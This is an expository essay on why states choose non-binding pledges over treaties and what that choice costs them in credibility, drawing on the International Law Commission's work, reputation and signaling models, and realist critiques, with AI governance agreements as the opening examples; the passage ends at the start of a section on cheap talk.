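# What states lose in credibility when they make international commitments non-binding

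## Binding and non-binding promises between states

States can choose whether their written promises to each other are legally binding. Governments have made both kinds of promise about artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognized that the most capable AI systems could cause serious harm and resolved to work together on the risks. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organization separate from the European Union, adopted a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. States that join it must keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

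A pledge is a commitment between states that is expressly or evidently not legally binding. Lawyers also call such texts soft law. A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be binding under international law, whatever its title. Ignoring either one breaks a promise, but a state that ignores a treaty it has joined also breaks the law. Scholars disagree about how much this legal breach matters, and in particular about whether the prospect of it makes other governments more likely to believe the promise.

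### How a text becomes binding

A text legally binds states if they meant it to. This rule is old but hard to apply, so the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of 34 jurists who codify and develop international law, took up non-binding agreements as a topic in 2023. *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (International Law Commission, 2026) lists five draft conclusions that the Commission has provisionally adopted, with commentaries, in its latest annual report. They are non-binding guidance for practitioners. *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026) reproduces their wording. Under the fourth conclusion, whether an agreement is binding depends on "the intention of the participants", and without an intention to be legally bound there is no treaty.

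A text is easy to classify if it includes a sentence saying that it is not legally binding. Under the fifth conclusion, such a sentence is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter. Mathias Forteau, the French jurist who leads the Commission's work on the topic as its special rapporteur, had first proposed "sufficient" alone. Mario Oyarzábal, another member, also wanted no qualifier, and in his *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports* (2026) he saw no reason to doubt an intention that the parties had put in writing. But Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained on behalf of the drafting committee that other provisions of the same text, such as a clause on settling disputes, might contradict the disclaimer. Few agreements will contain such a contradiction. A government can nearly always avoid being bound by adding one sentence, so leaving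 a promise non-binding is usually a deliberate choice, and other governments can read it as one.

Many texts, including the Bletchley Declaration, contain no such sentence, so readers have to infer the intention. In a first report to the United Nations in 2024, Forteau listed the clues that courts and scholars use most often. They include the terms of the text, its final clauses, the negotiators' authority, whether the agreement went through the domestic procedure for treaties, whether anyone registered it with the UN, and how the parties behaved afterwards. No single clue is decisive, so an agreement in the UN's treaty register may not be a treaty, and a "memorandum of understanding" may be one. In 2017, the International Court of Justice held that Somalia's memorandum with Kenya was binding, despite Somalia's objections.

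Wording is the clue that drafters control most directly. They write that the "parties shall" do something in a treaty, but in a pledge they call the states "participants" and prefer "should", "intend to" or "resolve to". Shelton (2008), in *Soft Law*, identifies clauses on ratification and entry into force as marks of a treaty. The Framework Convention has both, and its operative articles use "shall". The governments at Bletchley wrote "we resolve" and "we affirm", and did not provide for ratification.

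Those final clauses matter because a typical multilateral treaty passes through several steps before it binds anyone. Negotiators adopt a text. Governments sign it, which usually obliges them only not to defeat its purpose in the meantime. Each state then ratifies, meaning that it formally tells the others it consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force when enough states have done this. For the Framework Convention the threshold is five, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. (Some treaties skip ratification and bind on signature, as the memorandum between Kenya and Somalia did.)

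States sometimes follow a treaty that they signed but never ratified. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, or SALT II, was meant to cap American and Soviet nuclear missiles and bombers. President Carter signed it in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not seek ratification either. Both countries still followed the treaty's rules voluntarily for several years, each on condition that the other did (Guzman and Meyer 2010, *International Soft Law*). Legal force is therefore not always necessary for restraint, though it is unclear whether the promise influenced the two countries or the caps simply suited them both.

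### What follows from a breach

Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaks a treaty in force must stop the breach and make full reparation for the injury, whether by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as a formal apology. The injured state may also take countermeasures, which means withholding something it legally owes the wrongdoer, such as landing rights under an aviation agreement. Countermeasures must be proportionate, aim to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance and involve no force.

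The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties adds a remedy for a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may suspend or terminate it. If it has more, a state acting alone can generally suspend it only if the breach specially affects that state or radically changes the position of every party. The injured state can also sue if both states have accepted the jurisdiction of a court.

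None of these legal remedies follows from a broken pledge. The disappointed state may still recall its ambassador, cancel a summit or cut off aid, since states are normally free to do these things anyway. It may also stop keeping its own side of the pledge without justification, because it was never legally obliged to keep it. The right to suspend a treaty after a material breach therefore mostly gives treaty partners a freedom that pledge partners already have. The main remedies a treaty adds are the duty to make reparation, the right to retaliate by means that would otherwise be unlawful and, in some cases, access to a court.

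Outside observers can find it hard to tell from a state's reaction whether a broken commitment was legally binding. Shelton points out that a government may recall an ambassador or end foreign assistance either to punish a breach of law or to express political disapproval, and that retaliation for a broken non-binding pledge can look exactly like a countermeasure.

Most treaties have no one to enforce them. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction. If the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Parties to the Framework Convention that disagree about its meaning must negotiate or use another peaceful means they both accept. Neither can take the other to court under the convention alone.

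Guzman and Meyer raise the puzzle of why states routinely leave important final deals unenforceable when large firms seldom do. Companies often sign a non-binding letter of intent, but they do so on the way to a contract. Part of the explanation may be that a firm that makes a deal non-binding loses the help of courts and the officers who seize assets on their orders, whereas a state loses much less.

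### What a pledge can still do in law

A non-binding pledge can still matter legally. The Commission's definition covers written agreements that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. Fife explained that the drafters added "as such" to leave room for indirect consequences. They added "under international law" because a text that isn't binding between states may still be binding within one of them.

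The Commission has not yet adopted any conclusion on what the indirect consequences are. Forteau made preliminary observations on them in his third report and plans to propose conclusions in his next one, due in 2027. In the 2026 debate, by Santalova's account, several members accepted that pledges can play a legal role in at least these ways:

- A pledge can help to interpret a treaty. If the parties to a treaty later agree on a non-binding statement of what one of its terms means, a court may take the statement into account.
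- It can contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice and regard it as required by law.
- It can be a step toward a treaty. Shelton observes that non-binding declarations preceded nearly all of the recent global human rights conventions.

Members were warier of the idea that the principle of good faith might have consequences for states that make pledges. They were also warier of estoppel, a rule that can stop a state from going back on a position after another state has relied on it. Estoppel would matter most for credibility, because a general rule protecting those who relied on a pledge would make the pledge somewhat more like a treaty. Clarifying an old treaty or preparing a new one does little for a government that wants to know whether its partner will keep this promise. The Commission has shown little interest in such a rule.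 Oyarzábal conceded in May that non-binding agreements can have indirect legal effects, but he wanted the Commission to describe them only in general terms and to stay with established law. He feared that too much legal clarity would deprive states of an instrument they use more and more.

Governments have similar worries, and some have issued their own guidelines on non-binding agreements without waiting for the Commission. Forteau (2025), in *Presentation by Professor Forteau*, counted about twenty such states, including Australia, Colombia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vietnam. Some texts are hard to classify as binding or non-binding. Santalova mentions two regional codes of conduct against piracy that are expressly non-binding except for a single provision each. Forteau had held that one binding provision makes the entire agreement a treaty, and he has now promised to address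 such exceptions in the commentary.

### Legal form, precision, depth and monitoring

Legal form is whether a commitment is binding in law. People often confuse it with precision, depth and monitoring, which can vary independently of it. Precision is how exactly the text specifies what each state has to do. Depth is how far the agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. Monitoring is whether anyone checks that states comply.

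The term "soft law" encourages confusion between vague commitments and non-binding ones. Some scholars use it for vague obligations, including those in treaties. Guzman and Meyer reject that usage and keep the term for rules that are not binding, and Shelton insists that a treaty commitment in weak or general terms is still a legal obligation. A state that has promised in a treaty to "endeavor to cooperate" is bound, though a breach would be hard to prove. Non-binding commitments, conversely, can be precise and monitored. Agenda 21, the plan of action that governments adopted at the Rio environment conference in 1992, was not binding, yet a UN commission supervised how states carried it out. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States regarded as a political commitment, not a treaty, limited Iran's enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and relied on international inspectors to verify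 the limit. That made it considerably more precise and better monitored than many treaties.

Still, these features tend to come together in practice. States that ratify a text often also give it reporting duties and a dispute procedure, and lawyers have come to treat such provisions as evidence of legal form. Forteau's first report lists both monitoring and dispute settlement as clues. If states keep treaties better than they keep pledges, the cause could therefore be either legal status or monitoring. A fair test has to hold the content of the promise constant and change only its legal status, which is easier in a survey or a laboratory than with real agreements.

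### Credibility, and three views of what supplies it

A promise is credible to the extent that others expect it to be kept. If a builder promises to finish a kitchen by June, for example, the promise is more credible the more confident the homeowner is that the kitchen will be ready by then.

Several other terms describe what might raise or lower that expectation. Cheap talk is a message that the sender can give and later contradict without losing anything, like "June, no problem" from a builder passing through town. A costly signal is an act that reveals intentions because an insincere party would lose too much by doing it. For example, a builder who privately expected to finish in September would not agree to pay $200 for every day past the deadline. A reputation cost is what a promise-breaker loses in later dealings because others trust it less, as when neighbors hear about the half-built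 kitchen and hire someone else. An audience cost is the support that a leader loses, mainly at home, for going back on a public commitment. For example, the head of a residents' association might vow never to raise the fees, raise them, and lose the next election.

On the first view of promises between states, legal form adds credibility. Guzman and Meyer hold that breaking binding law costs a state more than breaking a pledge, through lost reputation, retaliation and the refusal of other states to go on complying. Knowing this, a state is less likely to break a treaty, and its partners have more reason to believe it. (The same costs can make a treaty unattractive, because some of them fall on the victim of the breach as well.)

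Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, deny that any wording has this effect. They argue that because nobody enforces a treaty, it is no more credible than any other statement of intent. In their view, states keep the agreements that suit them and would have behaved much the same without any agreement.

The third view is that non-binding pledges have an effect of their own. Shelton writes that they have sometimes proved as effective as law. Guzman and Meyer rank treaties higher, but their definition of soft law reflects the same idea, since it includes promises that "create expectations about future conduct".

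The first and third views are compatible because they make different comparisons. The first compares a treaty with a pledge of the same content, and the third compares a pledge with no promise at all. Realists expect little or no difference in either comparison. Someone who accepts the third view but rejects the first would conclude that a state loses no credibility by keeping its commitment non-binding.

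## How treaty form can make a promise more believable, and at what price

Nobody enforces most treaties, so anyone who thinks treaty form makes a promise more believable has to explain why breaking a treaty would harm a state more than breaking a pledge. In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson argues that, by long-standing convention, states stake their reputations on keeping the treaties they make.

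### Reputation as a bond

Lipson compares reputation to a performance bond, money that a contractor puts up before a job and forfeits for failing to do it. A state that breaks a treaty finds the next deal harder to make because its word no longer works as security. According to Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, potential partners allow for the risk of another breach, so they offer less in return for the state's promises, and some may refuse to deal with it at all. In September 1980, for example, Saddam Hussein declared Iraq's 1975 border agreement with Iran void, although the text called the frontiers "permanent and final". The consequences may have seemed remote at the time, but Lipson thinks such a step virtually rules out useful agreements on other border disputes.

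Lipson argues that informal agreements put less reputation at stake because their promises are less visible and more equivocal. In the secret part of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States let the Soviet Union know that it expected to remove its missiles from Turkey. If it had kept them there, few outsiders would have known it had reneged. A secret treaty has the same weakness, but a declaration that governments publish at a summit is visible. If such a declaration puts less reputation at stake than a treaty does, it must be because the commitment is more equivocal.

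A treaty makes a promise more believable only to the extent that the state signing it has a good reputation to lose. A state that others already distrust risks little by signing another treaty, and Lipson thinks it would need to offer something firmer, such as collateral or careful monitoring. Hitler and Stalin found their pact useful because each gained immediately from dividing Eastern Europe, and neither had to rely on the other's promises about the future. Reputation also matters less when the immediate stakes are very high. Lipson observes that states facing war are reluctant to rely too heavily on treaties with their allies. They have some reason for caution, since Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, cites research by Leeds in which allies reneged in wartime about 25% of the time.

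If reputation is what makes a state's promises believable, legal form is mainly a convention for announcing how much reputation the state has put at stake. According to *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (Raustiala 2008), Guzman compared treaty form to special red paper that everyone takes to mean a very serious commitment. On this view, a state could get the same effect by other means, such as inspections or a dispute clause, and only the overall level of commitment would matter. Raustiala thinks this is right to some degree.

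In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, Raustiala (2005) calls binding agreements "contracts" and non-binding ones "pledges". Depth and monitoring are matters of degree, but Raustiala treats an agreement as either legally binding or not. Guzman and Meyer instead see a spectrum that runs from treaties to purely political statements. If Raustiala is right, negotiators can make up for a non-binding form with better monitoring, but they cannot make a pledge slightly more binding.

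Governments sometimes want a formal treaty even after they have settled the content. In May 2002 the United States and Russia signed a treaty to cut their strategic nuclear weapons. A White House fact sheet that Raustiala quotes said it codified deep reductions that both presidents had already announced. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* cites a newspaper headline from that month, "Bush Wins Concessions—Putin Gets Formal Treaty", which presented the legal form as Russia's side of the bargain. One headline is weak evidence, but it suggests that Russia thought legal form was worth bargaining for.

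### Tying hands

A state can make a promise believable in two ways, which *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) calls tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they act so that breaking the promise would hurt them later, for example by angering voters at home. They sink costs when they spend something at the outset that they can't recover whatever they do next, for example by mobilizing troops. This makes the promise believable because only a sincere state would accept the loss.

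Tying hands is the older of the two ideas. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make its security commitments believable.

An example with invented numbers shows how putting a promise in a treaty could make a state more likely to keep it. One state promises another to limit some activity, knowing that it will later be tempted to cheat. The strength of the temptation is unknown in advance, but every value from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The state cheats if the temptation exceeds the penalty for doing so. If the penalty is 3 for breaking a non-binding pledge and 6 for breaking a treaty, the state keeps the pledge 30% of the time and the treaty 60% of the time.

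The other state has to decide whether to cooperate on the strength of the promise. It gains 4 if the first state complies and loses 4 if the first state cheats. With the pledge, it can expect 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.6, so it refuses. With the treaty, it can expect 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = +0.8, so it cooperates. The pledge did raise the chance of compliance to 30%, from practically zero without any promise or penalty, but this was not enough to change the other state's decision.

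Legal form does not always matter this much. The partner cooperates if the chance of compliance is higher than its possible loss divided by the sum of its possible gain and loss. With a gain of 4 and a loss of 4, the threshold is 50%, which happens to lie between what the pledge and the treaty can deliver. Changing the loss moves the threshold:

| Partner's loss if the promise fails | Compliance the partner needs | Expected value of pledge | Expected value of treaty | Partner accepts |
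| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | +0.5 | +2.0 | either |
| 4 | 50% | −1.6 | +0.8 | treaty only |
| 8 | 67% | −4.4 | −0.8 | neither |

In this example, a partner will trust the treaty but not a pledge only if it stands to lose between about 1.7 and 6. A partner with less to lose will accept a pledge, and one with more to lose will not trust even the treaty.

The example assumes that a state loses more by breaking a treaty than by breaking a pledge, which realists deny. The extra loss also need not come from law. The partner would accept a pledge if the state stood to lose slightly more than 5 by breaking it, whether because inspections made cheating more visible or because its leader had publicly vowed to keep it.

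### Sunk costs

Ratification can make a promise more believable even if it adds nothing to the penalty for a breach. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, and winning their votes can take considerable political effort. Lipson recounts that the key treaty on handing over the Panama Canal passed by a single vote in 1978, after intense lobbying by President Carter and significant amendments. A president who did not intend to keep a treaty would have little reason to make that effort.

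Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ratification fight leaves a government worse off by 2. An insincere state that would gain only 1.5 from winning its partner's trust would stay out. An insincere state that would gain 8 would ratify and still come out 6 ahead, and its partner could not tell it from a sincere one. A harder fight might not help, because a loss of 9 would keep out that insincere state but also a sincere state that expected to gain 5 from cooperating.

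Martin analyzes this in a general model. A state decides whether to join an institution, such as a treaty. A second state then decides whether to cooperate with the first, and the first state keeps or breaks its commitment. Some states are reliable, meaning they gain a lot from cooperation, but the second state cannot tell whether the first is one of them. Every state would cheat without an institution. The institution's penalty for cheating is large enough to restrain reliable states but not unreliable ones, which Martin considers typical of real institutions.

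If joining a treaty carries no burden, both reliable and unreliable states join, so a potential partner learns nothing about a state's reliability from seeing it join. The partner cooperates only if it already believes that reliable states are common enough. If joining carries a burden smaller than what an unreliable state can gain by cheating, after the penalty, some unreliable states still join and exploit their partners. If the burden is larger than that gain but smaller than what a reliable state gains from cooperation, only reliable states join, and the partner can safely cooperate with all of them. If it is larger still, no state joins.

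The middle range exists only because Martin assumes that a reliable state gains more from cooperating than an unreliable one gains from cheating, once the penalty is subtracted. The invented state that would gain 8 breaks this assumption, as might any state that expected a decisive advantage from successful deception. Some promises about powerful AI may create that expectation. Even where a middle range exists, no one adjusts the difficulty of ratification to fall within it. The two-thirds rule is fixed, and how hard a particular treaty is to ratify depends on Senate politics at the time, which may have nothing to do with how tempting it would be to cheat.

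Bluffing is therefore possible in Martin's model when the burden of entering a treaty is small, but leaders in Fearon's models never bluff with either kind of signal. The results probably differ partly because Fearon's leaders choose how strong a signal to send, whereas Martin's states face a fixed burden. Real signals are also hard to sort into the two types. Martin mentions Slantchev's objection that mobilizing troops costs money and improves the chances of winning, so it both sinks costs and changes later incentives. When Slantchev modeled this, Fearon's result that leaders never bluff no longer held. A ratified treaty is also mixed, since the fight for votes is a sunk cost and the reputation at stake ties the government's hands.

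Evidence for the signaling theory comes largely from the United States, where presidents can either send an agreement to the Senate as a treaty or conclude an executive agreement, which does not need a two-thirds vote. Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, argues that presidents go to the Senate to show other states that they intend to comply. If so, they should do it mainly when an agreement promises large benefits, and Martin tested this on US agreements from 1980 to 1999. But important agreements might go to the Senate for other reasons. Nyarko cites the rival explanation that senators pay selective attention to major agreements and insist on their role in those.

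Nyarko's own test compares how long agreements survive, and US agreements that went through the Senate as treaties have lasted longer than those Congress approved by ordinary majorities. This could be because the harder procedure signals a firmer commitment, or because presidents use it for agreements that would last anyway. Scholars also disagree about which type should be more durable. *Samsons or Methuselahs* mentions an argument that a president acting alone can more easily withdraw from a Senate treaty.

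A more basic limitation is that all this evidence compares a harder and an easier way of approving a binding commitment, rather than treaties and pledges. Executive agreements of the kind that Martin and Nyarko study are legally binding between states, just as Senate treaties are. The evidence can therefore show at most that hard-won domestic approval makes promises more reliable. A government that struggled to get a non-binding declaration through its parliament might send much the same signal.

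Developing countries sign bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors, partly to attract foreign money. Martin reports a study by Haftel in which investment responded to treaties that both states had ratified, but not to those they had only signed. This suggests that investors care more about the commitment than about the signal. But unlike most treaties, these entitle mistreated investors to compensation, and investors may be responding to that prospect.

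### What a refusal reveals

If sincere states are more willing than insincere ones to accept treaty form, a state that refuses it looks less sincere. Similarly, a homeowner has reason to doubt a builder who promises to finish by June but won't sign a contract with that deadline. A refusal is weaker evidence of insincerity when sincere states often refuse too.

Suppose that half the states in a negotiation are sincere, and that 10% of the sincere states and 70% of the insincere ones would refuse to make the promise a treaty. A state that refuses then has only a 12.5% chance of being sincere, down from 50%. But if domestic obstacles led 60% of sincere states and 80% of insincere ones to refuse, the chance would fall only to about 43%, so a partner would learn little from a refusal.

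Sincere states have many reasons to refuse a treaty, starting with delay. Lipson cites figures showing that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete and SALT II took seven. In 1991, according to a press report Lipson quotes, the United States and the European Community dropped the idea of a treaty on competition policy because it would be too complicated and would need the approval of Congress and the Community's member states. Instead, they discussed a more flexible arrangement for sharing information and settling disputes. Nothing in the report suggests that either side intended to break its commitments.

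The obstacles have not shrunk since. Nyarko counts only 19 treaties that the Senate approved during the Obama administration. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) find in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements in US practice. When most of a government's deals are non-binding, making another one reveals little about its commitment. It reveals somewhat more if the government could easily have bound itself. For example, a US president who could have concluded a binding executive agreement on the same subject cannot blame the two-thirds rule for making only a non-binding pledge.

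Domestic interest groups can push a state toward or away from a treaty. Raustiala notes that many of them consider bindingness necessary for international cooperation, and Guzman adds that groups lobbying for an agreement typically want a treaty. Other groups may want no commitment at all, and a non-binding pledge can be the compromise. In that case, the choice of a pledge over a treaty reflects the balance of domestic politics. That balance is relevant to whether the state will comply, but it does not show that the state intends to cheat.

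States also refuse treaties because they want flexibility, an argument Guzman attributes to Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, among others. In 2000, they argued that soft law lets states adapt their commitments to their own circumstances and helps when a problem is too poorly understood for anyone to foresee what a binding rule would do. Guzman finds this largely unconvincing as a reason for choosing a pledge. Each state would like flexibility for itself but wants its partner held to the bargain, and sanctions for breaking treaties are seldom severe enough to force states to comply when everyone would be better off if they did not. States that fear surprises can also write an escape clause or an easy exit into a treaty, so on Guzman's view a government that refuses a treaty for the sake of flexibility should have to explain why an escape clause would not be enough. Some of the disagreement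 is verbal, because Abbott and Snidal count imprecise treaty commitments as soft law and Guzman does not.

Guzman has since accepted a narrower version of the flexibility argument. In their 2010 article, Guzman and Meyer suggest that states may choose soft law when they are unsure whether current rules will still suit them later. A leading state can then depart from an outdated rule with little penalty and prompt the others to follow, which may be quicker than renegotiating a treaty. But a low penalty also makes it easier to depart from the rule for selfish reasons.

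Guzman and Meyer also point out that some promises do not need legal backing. In a coordination problem, each state wants to keep the agreement as long as the others do, so any text that settles which rule to follow will work. A pledge may take less bureaucratic effort than a treaty, and other states cannot judge a state's sincerity from its choice of a pledge.

### Why both sides may prefer the weaker promise

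Guzman assumes that treaty form deters breaches, and asks why two states that both want an agreement kept would still choose not to make it a treaty. His main answer, which does not depend on domestic politics or flexibility, is that the penalties for a breach are mostly wasted. When a builder pays a homeowner $200 for a day's delay, the homeowner gains what the builder loses. But if Russia broke an arms agreement with the United States, it would lose reputation around the world, and the United States would gain almost nothing except a more accurate idea of how far to trust Russia. Retaliation usually hurts the state that carries it out as well. A stronger commitment therefore makes breaches rarer but more destructive, and the parties have to weigh these effects before they sign.

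Guzman illustrates this with two countries that want stricter environmental rules. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain by violating the agreement whatever the other did, but each earns 5 if both comply and nothing if both violate. They are deciding whether to add a clause that lets a tribunal rule on violations, but Guzman says the analysis would be identical for the choice between a treaty and a pledge.

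Without the clause, the countries comply half the time, so each can expect 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. With it, a country that violates the agreement loses 2 in reputation. If the clause raises compliance to 60%, each country can expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, and they are better off without it. If it raises compliance to 70%, each can expect 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.9, and they should include it.

If p is the rate of compliance with the clause, the two designs are equally good when 5p − 2(1 − p) = 2.5. This simplifies to 7p = 4.5, so the break-even compliance rate is about 64%. The stronger design is worth having only if it prevents more than a quarter of the violations that would otherwise occur.

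How much the clause must improve compliance depends on how reliable the countries were to begin with. If they would comply 80% of the time anyway, the clause is worth including once it adds about 6 percentage points. If they would comply only 20% of the time, it has to add about 23. This fits Guzman's general conclusion that treaty form becomes less attractive as a violation becomes more likely. The result is awkward for anyone hoping to use treaties to restrain unreliable states, because the parties have most reason to fear the penalties in those cases.

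Guzman simplifies the example by assuming that both countries violate the agreement at the same time. The calculation therefore leaves out the danger of complying while the other side cheats, which kept the partner from accepting a pledge in the earlier example. Where that danger is serious, a treaty may be the only way to get any cooperation, and the parties may accept the waste.

When a breach is less serious, the wasted penalties can make a treaty worse than a pledge for the two states combined, even if the treaty would deter many breaches. In the earlier example, a partner with only 1 to lose was willing to accept either form. Moving from the pledge to the treaty is worth 1.5 to that partner. The promising state gives up cheating that would have been worth 1.35 to it on average, and its expected penalties rise from 2.1 to 2.4, so the two states together end up 0.15 worse off. If the penalties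 went to the partner as compensation instead of being lost, the two states together would be 0.15 better off with the treaty.

States could avoid much of this waste by agreeing that a violator must pay its victim. The law of state responsibility already requires reparation, but according to Guzman, violators almost never pay, and states almost never write money damages into their agreements. Guzman calls this something of a puzzle and does not try to solve it. Even the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is unusually strong, lets a winning state suspend trade concessions only until the violation ends, and gives it no compensation for past harm. Sanctions may be less wasteful if the leaders who impose them gain support at home, since the political benefit offsets some of the loss.

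Heavy penalties can also make an agreement fragile. Martin, drawing on work by Downs and Rocke, notes that the benefits of cooperation may drop unexpectedly while the penalty for reneging stays high. States might then leave the institution altogether, and cooperation would collapse. A milder penalty lets them stop complying for a while and then resume.

On these accounts, two governments can choose a non-binding pledge and fully intend to keep it. Their choice may still give anyone who relies on the pledge reason to worry. They most likely chose it because they thought a breach was fairly probable, or that a treaty would do little to prevent one. The lower penalty for breaking a pledge then makes a breach somewhat more likely.

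## The realist objection, and when cheap talk still informs

Lipson and Guzman both assume that a state loses more by breaking a treaty than by breaking a pledge. Realists doubt that it loses much by breaking either, since no higher authority exists to punish states.

### Covenants without the sword

The objection is old. Thomas Hobbes (1651), in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, wrote that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to frighten people into keeping their agreements. Kingdoms have no sovereign above them, and Hobbes compared them to the small families of earlier times, which lived by robbing one another.

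The party that performs first takes the greatest risk. In *Of Man*, the first part of the book, Hobbes reasoned that this party has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger. An agreement that rests on trust alone therefore becomes void on any reasonable suspicion. But the suspicion must have a new cause, since a fear that did not stop a party from promising cannot excuse it from performing. For example, a weak prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one must keep it until some new and just cause of fear arises.

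Hobbes also asked whether a more solemn form strengthens a promise. He thought an oath adds nothing to the obligation, because a lawful covenant binds without it, but can add to the fear of breaking faith, because the swearer invites God's vengeance. Similarly, making an international promise legally binding helps only if the state expects breaking the law to have bad consequences beyond those of breaking a promise.

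Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) gave a well-known modern version of the objection. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that all states can do each other some military harm, and that none can be certain of another's intentions. He concludes that states that want to survive fear each other and try to gain power over their rivals. He defines institutions as rules for how states should cooperate and compete, which states typically write into formal agreements. He argues that these rules reflect the interests of the great powers and have "no independent effect on state behavior".

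Fear of cheating is greatest in military matters, where a cheat may gain enough of an advantage to inflict a decisive defeat. This danger also weakens the reputation argument. A good reputation brings benefits over many later deals, but as Mearsheimer points out, a state that loses in the short run may not survive long enough to receive them.

Mearsheimer accepts that states sometimes cooperate. The superpowers signed several arms control agreements during the Cold War, and he thinks such deals are possible when they roughly match the distribution of power and ease worries about cheating. A record of kept agreements therefore does not refute him. He argued that governments value institutions so highly because American policymakers are hostile to realism. Keohane and Martin (1995) challenged that explanation in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, and it also does little to account for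 Russia's apparent wish for a formal treaty in 2002. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still describes great-power competition as endemic.

### Treaties are words too

The realist objection counts against most treaties as much as against pledges, so a critic who dismisses a summit declaration as mere words and calls for a treaty instead cannot rely on Hobbes or Mearsheimer. That critic must think legal form matters, perhaps because breaking a treaty does more damage to a state's reputation or because a treaty is harder to get approved at home.

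The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner apply the objection more consistently in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They explain state behavior by interests, coercion, and repeated dealings in which each side cooperates so that the other will. On their account, treaties and non-legal agreements work in the same way, mainly by making clear what counts as cooperation, and legal status does not itself make states more likely to comply. They accept that choosing a treaty can convey information, because a legislature usually has to consent to it and because states by convention treat treaties as more serious.

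That concession brings them close to Lipson, who also sees treaty form as a convention. They still disagree with him, mostly about how much a state loses by flouting that convention.

### Whether a broken treaty costs more

Guzman and Meyer reason that a treaty is the most solemn promise a state can make, so breaking one must damage the state's reputation more. A skeptic could reply that this only restates the claim, because it doesn't explain why anyone should think worse of a state for breaking a solemn promise than for breaking a plain one.

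One answer is that breaking a treaty reveals more about a state than breaking a pledge does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all states are reliable and that unreliable states break any promise half the time. Reliable states break 30% of their pledges but only 10% of their treaties. A state that breaks a pledge then still has a 37.5% chance of being reliable, compared with about 17% for a state that breaks a treaty.

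Observers in this example are right to judge the treaty breach more harshly only because reliable states take more care over treaties. Those states, in turn, may take more care because they expect the harsher judgment, so the convention sustains itself. If observers stopped distinguishing between treaties and pledges, breaking a treaty could stop hurting a state's credibility more than breaking a pledge does.

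George Downs and Michael Jones raised a different doubt in 2002, arguing that a state may have different reputations on different subjects and with different partners. If a country broke a fisheries treaty, its trading partners might then trust it as much as before.

Suppose a state has ten equally important relationships, and that breaking a treaty does 4 units of damage to each relationship affected, while breaking a pledge does 2. If the breach affects all ten, breaking the treaty does 20 more units of damage than breaking the pledge. If it affects only one, the difference is 2. Breaking the treaty is twice as harmful in both cases, but a difference of 2 will outweigh far fewer temptations.

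Guzman argues, both alone and with Meyer, that such questions affect how strongly reputation works, not whether it works. Guzman and Meyer say the same about whether a reputation belongs to a state or only to the government in office. But credibility depends mostly on how strong the effect is, because a partner needs to know whether the penalty for breaking a commitment exceeds the temptation to break it.

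Guzman and Meyer acknowledge that the reputational penalty for a breach can be weak. Even a total loss of reputation may not deter a state. Outsiders often cannot observe what happened, and without a neutral judge, the victim may be unable to convince them. States also have thousands of legal commitments, so a state's reputation is unlikely to depend on any one of them. Guzman and Meyer argue from this that states need not be especially cautious about each new commitment. But the same point suggests that a state with a good record can probably breach a commitment occasionally without much damage to its reputation.

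Brewster (2013), in *Pricing Compliance*, argues that a tribunal can make a breach less damaging to a state's reputation, even though it publicly identifies who broke the agreement. If a treaty specifies a remedy, observers may think a breach is acceptable as long as the state provides it. And since nobody can force a state to comply with the remedy, doing so voluntarily makes the state look cooperative. Similarly, neighbors who would otherwise call a builder unreliable for finishing late may still think well of him if he pays an agreed $200 for each late day.

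A remedy can work as a price or a punishment, depending on its size. According to Brewster, a remedy that removes the gains from a breach can make the rule seem more mandatory, while one that only compensates the victim, or applies only to future harm, can make the rule seem optional. Suppose a state that breached a treaty with no remedy would lose 4 units through damage to its reputation. Adding a remedy that takes 1 unit from the state but halves the reputational damage would reduce its total loss to 3. Some governments may want this, because an agreement that tolerates some breaches can be easier to sustain.

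Brewster compares treaties with and without formal remedies, and draws most of her examples from trade and investment. Her argument gives no reason to think that states lose more by breaking a pledge than by breaking an ordinary treaty. But it does mean that negotiators who add a tribunal and a modest remedy to a treaty may make the promise less believable than they intended.

### When costless messages inform

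If realists are right that a state loses nothing by breaking its word, its promises are cheap talk. They might still be informative, and economists have found that this depends on how far the speaker and the listener want the same thing.

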